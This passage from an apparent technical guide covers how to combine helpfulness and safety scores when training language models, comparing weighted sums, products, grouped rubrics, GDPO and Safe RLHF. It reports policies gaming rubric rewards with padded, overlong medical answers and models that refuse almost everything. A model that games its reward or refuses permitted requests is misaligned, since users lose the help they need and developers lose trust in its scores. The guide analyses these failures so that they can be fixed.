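A rubric judge is the better choice when experts can say what a good response must contain, or when the requirements differ between prompts or change often. It also suits a developer who has few ratings or has to explain why a response scored badly. The medical assistant's check for dangerous instructions is a good use of a rubric judge.

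A trained reward model is better for qualities that people can recognise more easily than describe. Mu and colleagues point out that it is hard to write rules for what makes an essay high-quality. A reward model is also much faster than a language model judge, which matters when training involves millions of responses. It may be the only practical option if the available judge makes too many mistakes.

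Many developers will want both written rules and a reward model. In the OpenAI system, the rules controlled refusals while the reward model continued to score general helpfulness. Similarly, the developer of a writing assistant could use a rubric to score an essay's length and required content, and a reward model to score how well it reads.

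## Combining the dimensions into one number

GRPO and best-of-N sampling need a single number for each response, so a developer with several dimension scores has to combine them. The combining rule determines how much a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. Suppose three responses to the same prompt have the following scores, on scales from 0 to 1. The highest result under each rule is in bold.

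| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal-weight mean | Product | Helpfulness, if safety is at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | **0.70** | 0.40 | Rejected |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | **0.42** | Rejected |
| C | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | **0.25** |

With the mean, A beats B because it scores 0.4 higher on helpfulness and only 0.3 lower on safety. The product favours B because neither of its scores is very low. Only C meets the safety limit, so it is selected however unhelpful it is. Lowering the minimum to 0.7 would select B, and lowering it to 0.4 would select A.

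### What a weighted sum cannot select

None of the three responses beats another on both dimensions, so all of them are on the Pareto front. It might seem that some set of weights would select B, but none does. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the scores are:

- A: 0.4 + 0.6w
- B: 0.7 − 0.1w
- C: 1 − 0.75w

B beats A only if w is below 0.429 and beats C only if w is above 0.462, so no weight puts B above both. B comes closest when w is 0.444, where A and C tie at 0.667 and B scores 0.656.

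On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, the line from C to A passes through a safety of 0.72 at B's helpfulness of 0.6. B's safety is 0.70, so it lies below the line. A weighted sum can select a response between two others only if it lies on or beyond the line that joins them, so no weights select B. If B's safety were 0.73, it would win at some weights. In the wasp example in the first section, the shop-bought foam was well beyond the line between the other two responses, and equal weights selected it.

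A developer who tries many weights may therefore see only very helpful or very safe responses and wrongly conclude that the policy can't produce anything in between.

Never selecting B is a problem only if the developer cares about individual responses rather than averages. A policy that gave A 47 percent of the time and C 53 percent would average 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.72 for safety, slightly better than always giving B. But 47 percent of users would get a response with a safety score of 0.4. If that is unacceptable, the developer needs a different kind of rule.

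### Where weights come from

Weights work like exchange rates. To train a policy with the HelpSteer2 reward model, Wang and colleagues gave each response a score of

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

so one point of correctness was worth about 1.2 points of helpfulness. They sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair for preference training.

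These weights were chosen because they best separated the better response from the worse one in RewardBench pairs, so they don't measure how much users value each quality. The full search also gave complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity a weight of −0.4, but the training score left both out. This was probably wise, because a preference for complex language may help to rank existing responses, but a policy rewarded for it could learn to use specialist language with every reader.

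The individual weights are also hard to interpret. For a larger reward model, the same search gave helpfulness a weight of only 0.3 and correctness 0.74. People's ratings on these two dimensions are so closely correlated that moving weight from one to the other changes few rankings.

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that searching for weights on a benchmark also risks leaking its answers into the scorer. The HelpSteer2 reward model's RewardBench result used weights fitted to RewardBench itself. The effect was probably small, because five weights can't encode the answers to thousands of pairs, but fitting them to a separate set of comparisons would have avoided the problem.

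### Unequal spreads change the weights

A dimension's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. If every response gets 4 for coherence, coherence can't affect which one ranks highest, whatever its weight. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the scores gives a rough measure of influence. The table shows this product for the HelpSteer2 weights, using the standard deviation of the human ratings.

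| Dimension | Weight | Share of total weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 34% | 1.27 | 0.83 | 39% |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 42% | 1.27 | 1.02 | 48% |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 24% | 0.65 | 0.29 | 14% |

Coherence has nearly a quarter of the weight but only about a seventh of the influence. Even a seventh overstates its role, because helpfulness and correctness usually rise and fall together, so their combined contribution varies about six times as much as coherence's. A reward model's scores will have different spreads from the human ratings, so a developer should calculate these figures from the scores being used.

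For GRPO and best-of-N, the relevant spread in scores is among responses to the same prompt. If the responses to one prompt range from 0.2 to 0.9 for helpfulness but only from 0.95 to 1 for safety, then with equal weights, helpfulness can change the mean by 0.35 and safety by only 0.025. Differences in the mean therefore come almost entirely from helpfulness.

A developer can correct for this by dividing each dimension's scores by their standard deviation before applying the weights. The standard deviations change as the policy learns, so the developer needs to recheck them during training. Rescaling is a bad idea when nearly all the responses get the same score, because it magnifies tiny and probably meaningless differences. A firm limit works better than a larger weight for a rare but serious failure.

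### Setting weights without a search

Li and colleagues propose a way to set weights from the ratings alone. They had Llama 3 70B rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. For each rule k, they calculated the entropy of its ratings:

Hₖ = −Σ p(z) ln p(z)

where p(z) is the share of responses that got rating z. Entropy is 0 if every response gets the same rating and highest if all the ratings are equally common. In these data, rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 in one dataset and −0.96 in the other.

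ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−Hₖ/2). For example, a rule with five equally common ratings has an entropy of 1.61, and a rule with 90 percent of its ratings at one value and 10 percent at another has an entropy of 0.33. If these were the only two rules, their weights would be 0.34 and 0.66.

| Weights for the ten rules | Accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs |
|---|---|
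| One rule chosen at random | 76.4% |
| Random weights | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% |
| Learned gate that varies the weights with the prompt, as in ArmoRM | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% |

Almost all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of test prompts, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 percent. With a different base model, ENCORE scored 83.1 percent and equal weights scored 77.7. The researchers did not train a policy with any of these scores.

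But a rule's entropy doesn't measure its accuracy. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy, so it would get the largest weight and contribute nothing. A rule that gives half the responses a 0 and half a 1 has the highest entropy possible with two ratings, even if every rating is correct. The paper includes a proof that high-entropy rules should get little weight, but it assumes these rules don't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

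Giving more weight to low-entropy rules may also help by evening out each rule's influence, since the scores from these rules often vary little. The study doesn't show how much this matters, because none of the methods it compared rescaled the scores. A developer with a few hundred labelled comparisons can measure each rule's accuracy directly, which is safer than inferring it from entropy.

A language-model judge can also choose the weights for each task. Loye and colleagues tested this with RUBAS, their four-dimension score for agents. Across three models, fixed weights led to safety scores between 0.1 and 3.0 points higher than weights chosen by the judge. Scores for useful tool use ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher. These differences are small and could be noise, but the researchers kept fixed weights because they are simpler and easier to reproduce. In the final system,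 all tasks of the same type (benign, sensitive or harmful) have the same weights.

Leaving out a dimension made more difference than adjusting the weights. Without the response safety dimension, the safety score fell by 12.0 points to 72.1. Without the argument safety dimension, which covers the inputs an agent gives its tools, the safety score rose by 6.2 points but useful tool use fell by 3.8. Developers should probably spend more time choosing dimensions than adjusting their weights.

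### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product in the safe-completion training of GPT-5. For each response to a safety-related prompt, Yuan and colleagues calculated

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 for a response that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. Helpfulness includes the indirect kind described in the second section, such as a well-explained refusal that offers useful alternatives.

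With a product, the benefit of improving one dimension depends on the level of the other. Raising A's safety by 0.1 adds 0.1 to its product, because A's helpfulness is 1.0, while the same increase for B adds only 0.06. With an equal-weight mean, both gain 0.05. The product therefore strongly rewards a policy for making very helpful but risky responses safer, and very safe but unhelpful ones more helpful.

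Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the limits of the safety policy, but multiplying the two scores does not strictly enforce those limits. Response A, with a safety score of 0.4, still scores higher overall than the perfectly safe response C. The credit for indirect help makes this less likely. If C suggested good alternatives and its helpfulness rose to 0.5, its product would be 0.5 and it would beat both A and B.

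A product also requires scales with a meaningful zero. Suppose a developer converts the scores to a 1-to-5 scale. A becomes (5, 2.6), with a product of 13.0, and B becomes (3.4, 3.8), with a product of 12.9. A now has the higher product, although the responses have not changed. The same conversion would not affect which response a weighted sum selects. Developers should therefore rescale 1-to-5 ratings to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying them.

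The researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to either comply with or refuse each request, and the other had safe-completion training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt and a language model as grader. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on other prompts. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe responses was more than 1 point higher with safe-completion training, on a scale from 1 to 4.

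People reached similar conclusions. Three to five reviewers compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, and judged safety for themselves without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

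The remaining failures were also less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. However, those two models differ in many other ways. In the controlled comparison, safety fell slightly on malicious requests.

This is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole but weak evidence for multiplying the two scores. The researchers did not test a weighted sum of them. They also changed the supervised training before reinforcement learning, teaching the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives. That change could account for much of the improvement. The paper dates from August 2025, and OpenAI may use a different reward in its later models.

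### When an unsafe answer should count against the model

OpenAI's formula gives 0 both to a response that severely violates the policy and to a safe response that doesn't help at all. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) uses a signed product instead. Its CoSA score evaluates models that adapt to different safety requirements, such as those of a games company that allows violence but not severed limbs. A judge rates each response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the rating is multiplied by +1 if the response is safe under the stated requirements or −1 if it is not. The CoSA score is the average of these products.

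A refusal with no helpful content gets 0, and a fully helpful but unsafe response gets −1. If the judge counts a safety score of 0.5 or more as safe, A gets −1.0, B gets 0.6 and C gets 0.25. If the threshold is 0.9, B gets −0.6 and C ranks first. A ranks last in both cases, but second under the ordinary product.

The sign makes sense when a more helpful reply to a harmful request does more harm, as with instructions for making a weapon. It works poorly for harms unrelated to helpfulness. A reply that insults the user and ignores the question would score about 0, the same as a polite refusal.

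*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the CoSA score to newer models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest safety rate, 97.6 percent, but an average CoSA score of 0.154. The researchers' own model was slightly less safe, at 95.9 percent, but scored higher, at 0.201. On two benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b's helpfulness was 0.03 to 0.04, which suggests that it refused almost everything.

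Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem on the WildJailbreak benchmark. Its average helpfulness was 0.81, but only 31.2 percent of its responses were safe, and its CoSA score was −0.404. If its safe and unsafe responses had been equally helpful, the score would have been about −0.30, so the unsafe responses must have been more helpful, averaging about 0.88 compared with 0.65 for the safe ones. This is a good reason to multiply the scores for each response before averaging, since the two overall averages don't show this difference.

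A CoSA score should still be reported with the safety rate, because models with different safety rates can get the same score. A model that always gives safe responses with a helpfulness of 0.2 scores 0.2, and so does a model that is always fully helpful but unsafe in 40 percent of its responses.

### Criteria that must all hold

In a long rubric, a weighted sum lets a response make up for missing something essential by including many minor points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much damage this can do. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which are similar to the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used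 in training. One of these criteria is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The responses also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation.

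The researchers argue that the weighted sum caused this by paying a fixed amount for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about whether someone needs urgent care, and it is much easier to produce. Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group counts only if all its criteria hold, and its weight is the sum of theirs:

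reward = Σ Wₖgₖ / Σ Wₖ

where Wₖ is the weight of group k, and gₖ is 1 if every criterion in the group holds and 0 otherwise.

In the second section's example, a parent's toddler has swallowed a button battery. A rubric for the response might have four equally weighted criteria in two groups. The first group requires the response to say "go to an emergency department now" and to put that first. The second requires it to explain the danger and give advice on prevention. A long response that meets everything except putting the instruction first scores 0.75 with a weighted sum, but 0.5 with groups because it fails the first group. A short response that gives only the instruction scores 0.5 either way. Grouping removes the long response's advantage but doesn't put the short one ahead, because the group scores are still added together.

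ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failing it, such as delaying urgent care. This lets the judge penalise faults that none of the original criteria mention.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
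| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| One overall rating based on the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the responses by 42 percent hardly helped, and neither did raising the weights of critical criteria. Even ProRubric left appropriateness well below the untrained model's.

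Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the strictness of the groups does not seem to matter. A single overall rating also worked about as well, which fits the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that overall ratings generally produced better results than adding up separate marks. In all three methods, no criterion adds a fixed amount to the score by itself.

**A missing criterion was also part of the problem.** The researchers added one criterion to every rubric to check whether the response answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. This raised appropriateness to 34.2 with a weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping did, and to 43.1 with ProRubric. Coverage did not fall in either case. They don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion is so close to what the physicians' criteria test. That is fair for an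 experiment, but a developer who knows what a rubric is missing should add it. Mahmoud and colleagues had already attributed a similar fall in quality to rubrics that left out important failures.

The result does not depend on one judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses in the table, and a different model provided the training rewards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65). A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave lower scores but a similar pattern: 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 after training on the weighted sum and 20.3 with ProRubric. In comparisons without a rubric, both judges rated the untrained model above the one trained on a weighted sum, but they disagreed about whether ProRubric was better than no training.

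Fine-tuning the same model on example responses supplied with the dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as ProRubric, so the training data were not the cause either. The fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark, while the ProRubric model lost almost nothing. Still, a developer with good example responses should try fine-tuning on them before building an elaborate reward.

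The effect of penalizing drift from the original model also depended on the combining rule. A strong penalty kept appropriateness high mainly by preventing the policy from learning much. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. This looks like a better compromise than ProRubric without a penalty.

The effect was weaker outside medicine. The researchers trained separate models for three other domains and scored all four models on general questions, such as whether the response addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. The table gives the change from the untrained model.

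| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

One likely reason is that many medical criteria reward a response for merely mentioning something. In a test before training, adding a relevant term to existing responses without explaining it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100 in medicine but had no clear effect in science, where criteria often require a derivation. Grouping the original science criteria helped little, so most of ProRubric's gain in science came from rewriting them. On a benchmark of research questions, where broad coverage is the aim, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9.

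### Which rule suits which requirement

The choice of rule depends on whether strength in one quality really can make up for weakness in another.

| Kind of requirement | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| More of one quality can make up for less of another, as with clarity and detail | Weighted sum | Lopsided responses can win, and unequal spreads distort the weights |
| A response needs some of both qualities to be useful | Product | A very helpful response can still win with a poor safety score |
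| Nothing can excuse a failure, as with dangerous instructions | Minimum score or pass-or-fail check | Small scoring errors near the limit can decide the result |
| Several steps are useful only together, as with urgent medical advice | Group that must all hold | Large groups can leave the policy with little to learn from |
| Better help makes a violation worse | Signed product | Harmful but unhelpful responses get almost no penalty |

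All-or-nothing rules are a particular problem in GRPO, which learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. When ProRubric put every criterion into one group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled responses. Partial credit, or several smaller groups, gives the policy more to learn from. Limits can apply to an average across responses or to each response separately. Safe RLHF limits the average harm across responses, while the conditional rewards in GDPO, another training method, give credit for one quality only if the same response does well enough on another.

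Most scores will need more than one rule. For the medical assistant in the second section, any response that fails the check for dangerous instructions should rank below every response that passes. A second group of checks could require the response to recommend the right level of care and to put that advice first if the situation is urgent. Usefulness, accuracy and confidence could then go into a weighted sum, perhaps with a minimum for accuracy. RUBAS also combines rules. It gives a whole dimension a penalty score if the response fails a non-negotiable criterion, but it then adds the dimension scores together, so a good result on another dimension can offset part of the penalty. That would not be acceptable for dangerous medical instructions.

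A developer can test the combined score before training anything. ProRubric did this by editing 300 responses and checking how the reward changed. With the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by less than 1 point out of 100, while naming an extra item raised it by 7.3. Even with ProRubric's own method, deleting the advice lowered the reward by only 2.2 points. A developer who sees results like these should change the rule or the criteria before training, because the reward barely penalizes a policy for leaving out the advice.

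## Training a model against several dimensions at once

GRPO converts the combined scores of each group of responses into advantages, numbers that determine how much more or less likely training makes each response. This conversion can erase differences between dimensions, so the outcome depends on the training method as well as the combining rule.

### How GRPO and GDPO treat several rewards

Suppose a policy gives two responses to a prompt, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for using the right format. GRPO adds up each response's points, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. GRPO therefore gives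 a response that wins on both dimensions the same advantage as one that wins on only one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, present a method from Nvidia that normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

| Points for response 1 (correct, format) | Points for response 2 | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
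| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −1.4142, +1.4142 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

The last row is a pure trade-off, and the policy learns nothing from it under either method. GDPO gives the first response +0.7071 for correctness and −0.7071 for format, which add up to zero. The paper suggests that GDPO would preserve the difference when three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, but those advantages also add up to zero. When two rewards conflict directly, only unequal weights can favor one response over another, so developers using GDPO still have to decide which reward matters more.

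Normalising each reward gives every dimension a similar influence on each prompt, but it also magnifies tiny differences when nearly all the responses score the same.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task. One was tool calling, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and it used the right format 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 1 and 2, but the smaller model never learned the format when trained that way.

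In mathematics, models were rewarded for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, training with GDPO gave higher accuracy than training with GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, equal accuracy in one and lower accuracy in four. The GDPO-trained models exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. The largest gain in accuracy was 6.3 points, on the AIME contest, which has only 30 problems.

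The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for coding. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher on all four benchmarks. Adding a third reward for code that runs without errors removed most of this advantage, but GDPO then produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

These results make GDPO a reasonable default when programs can check the rewards. The study did not test it with noisier scores, such as a reward model's ratings of helpfulness and safety.

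### When one reward is easier than another

In the mathematics experiments, the policy learned to be brief within about 100 steps, but its accuracy fell during that time. Liu and colleagues tested whether reducing the weight on length would help, trying values of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect.

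A dimension's weight can strengthen or weaken its learning signal only if the responses differ on that dimension. When the reward combines correctness and length, and every response to a hard problem is wrong, only length affects the update. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then cancels the length weight.

A conditional reward pays for the easy quality only when the response does well enough on the hard one:

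easy reward = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold t of 1 for correctness, a wrong answer gets 0 however short it is, a long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2. The table gives AIME results for a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.4 percent before training and exceeded the length limit 85.6 percent of the time.

| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
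|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for any short response | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Paid only if the answer is correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward improved accuracy under both methods but led to more overlong responses. With GDPO, the resulting model was more accurate than the original and far briefer. The effect of changing the length weight also became more predictable, with lower weights steadily leading to more long responses.

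The medical assistant's developer could use the same rule to reward a considerate tone only in responses that meet an accuracy threshold. The policy has to meet that threshold at least some of the time. If no response to a prompt meets it, the policy gets no reward for tone and learns nothing about tone from that prompt.

### Safe RLHF: a penalty that adjusts itself

A developer may know how much harm is tolerable without knowing what weight would keep the model within that limit. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) determine the weight during training.

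Following the BeaverTails procedure, crowdworkers labeled responses as safe or unsafe and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Separating the questions made the answers more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

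The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, R. The harm labels trained a cost model, C, with this loss for each pair:

−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), response 1 is the more harmful one, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, which makes zero the boundary between them. Comparisons alone cannot set this boundary. A safe response with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of +2 adds 2.13.

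Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. The policy's objective at each step is

(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the current price of harm. Suppose one response has 2 more points of reward than another and 1.5 more points of cost. It comes out ahead when λ is 1 but behind when λ is 1.5. After each update, the multiplier moves according to

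ln λ_new = ln λ_old + αλ_old × (average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. An average cost of −1 would be 2 points over the limit and would raise λ to 1.08. An average cost of −5 would lower it to 0.92. The price of harm therefore rises while the policy is too harmful and falls once it has met the limit, which leaves more room to improve helpfulness.

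Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each round they generated responses with the latest version of the model, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models on them, and then used those to train the language model further. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to provoke harmful responses from the model and added the prompts that succeeded to their prompt set.

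The share of responses to the test prompts that human labelers judged harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 percent. In human evaluations, the final model's Elo rating, a measure based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. This corresponds to beating the original model in about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons, respectively.

The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one dimension but worsened the other, and GPT-4 judged even the models trained with weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the Safe RLHF model. But once λ settles, Safe RLHF also maximises a weighted sum, so a more careful search might have found a fixed weight that worked about as well. The practical advantage of Safe RLHF is that a developer can set a limit on harm without running that search.

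The limit works only as well as the cost model measures safety. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the safety labels in training. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, and a safe response can get a cost above zero because it lost to even safer ones. They also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe rating to a response telling a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith or wait.

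Their alternative is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's output as the cost and found that it improved harmlessness much less. The two studies used different data and classifiers, so it is still unclear which approach works better. Before relying on a cost of zero as the boundary, a developer should test the cost model on harmless responses that mention dangerous subjects.

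### Why a limit on the average is not enough

Dai and colleagues initially wanted every response to meet the limit, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter condition. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that an extremely cautious answer to one user can then offset a dangerous answer to another. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though half its responses are harmful.

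Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C in the penalty with max(C, 0). The two responses now contribute 0 and 5, so the safe one can't offset the harmful one. The penalty's weight can rise during training but never falls. In one experiment, the starting model met the average limit although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

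They also trained Llama 3.2 3B with both methods:

| | Average cost | Within the limit, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's average cost was well below the limit of zero, yet 23 percent of its responses exceeded that limit. RePO had far fewer responses over the limit and slightly higher average helpfulness. However, its average cost was also much lower, so part of its gain could come from stronger overall pressure to reduce cost. A Safe RLHF run with a stricter limit would have helped separate the effect of this pressure from that of RePO's method. GPT-4's lower figures come from a largely different set of prompts, but they are a reason not to judge safety only with the cost model used in training.

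The high-confidence version of Safe RLHF deals with a different weakness. An average measured on a sample may meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, first train under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin to the average cost based on how much the costs vary. They then test the finished model on prompts kept out of training and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

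average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

where m is the number of test responses and t depends on the confidence required. The method returns the model only if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the limit is 0, the measured average is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. At 90 percent confidence, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 test responses the bound is −0.10 and the model passes, but with 400 it is +0.12 and the model fails.

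In 30 trials, the method never returned a model that was unsafe by this standard. When it was compared once with ordinary Safe RLHF at each of five limits, it met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. But the guarantee covers only the average cost, so the model with costs of −10 and 5 could still pass given enough data. The guarantee also holds only if the cost model is right and users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

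In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) introduce a later method called RAD, which compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's, percentile by percentile. It can give more weight to the most harmful responses. They report better harmlessness than Safe RLHF, including on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, with similar helpfulness. But their constraint adds up the percentiles where the policy improves without subtracting those where it gets worse, so a developer would still need to check the most harmful responses directly.

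Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier λ, which has to be adjusted, with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess small. For example, if rewards never exceed 10 in size, a penalty of 100 keeps the excess to 0.1. The method still limits only the average cost.

### Training on preference pairs

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the policy must keep producing new responses for the scorers to rate. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of response pairs instead. It treats β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of response y, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the original model give to y, and β is a constant. It then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair.

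The simplest way to cover two dimensions is to mix pairs chosen for helpfulness with pairs chosen for safety. But a safety pair doesn't record which response was more helpful. If the safer response is usually a flat refusal, the policy learns to refuse.

MODPO (Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization) trains on preference pairs for one dimension and corrects for the others using reward models that score the same responses. Suppose helpfulness and safety have equal weight, and the chosen response leads by 3 points on helpfulness but trails by 2 on safety. MODPO trains the policy towards an overall lead of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so the policy learns only a slight preference for that response.

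Several methods build on this idea. MO-ODPO generates new pairs during training, SPO trains on one dimension after another, and OrthAlign is designed to keep the updates for different dimensions from interfering with each other. SafeDPO, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes as a version of Safe RLHF, turns the constrained problem into supervised learning.

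Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, compared some of these methods using a Llama 3 model and a mixture of safety and helpfulness data:

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on mixed pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
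| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |

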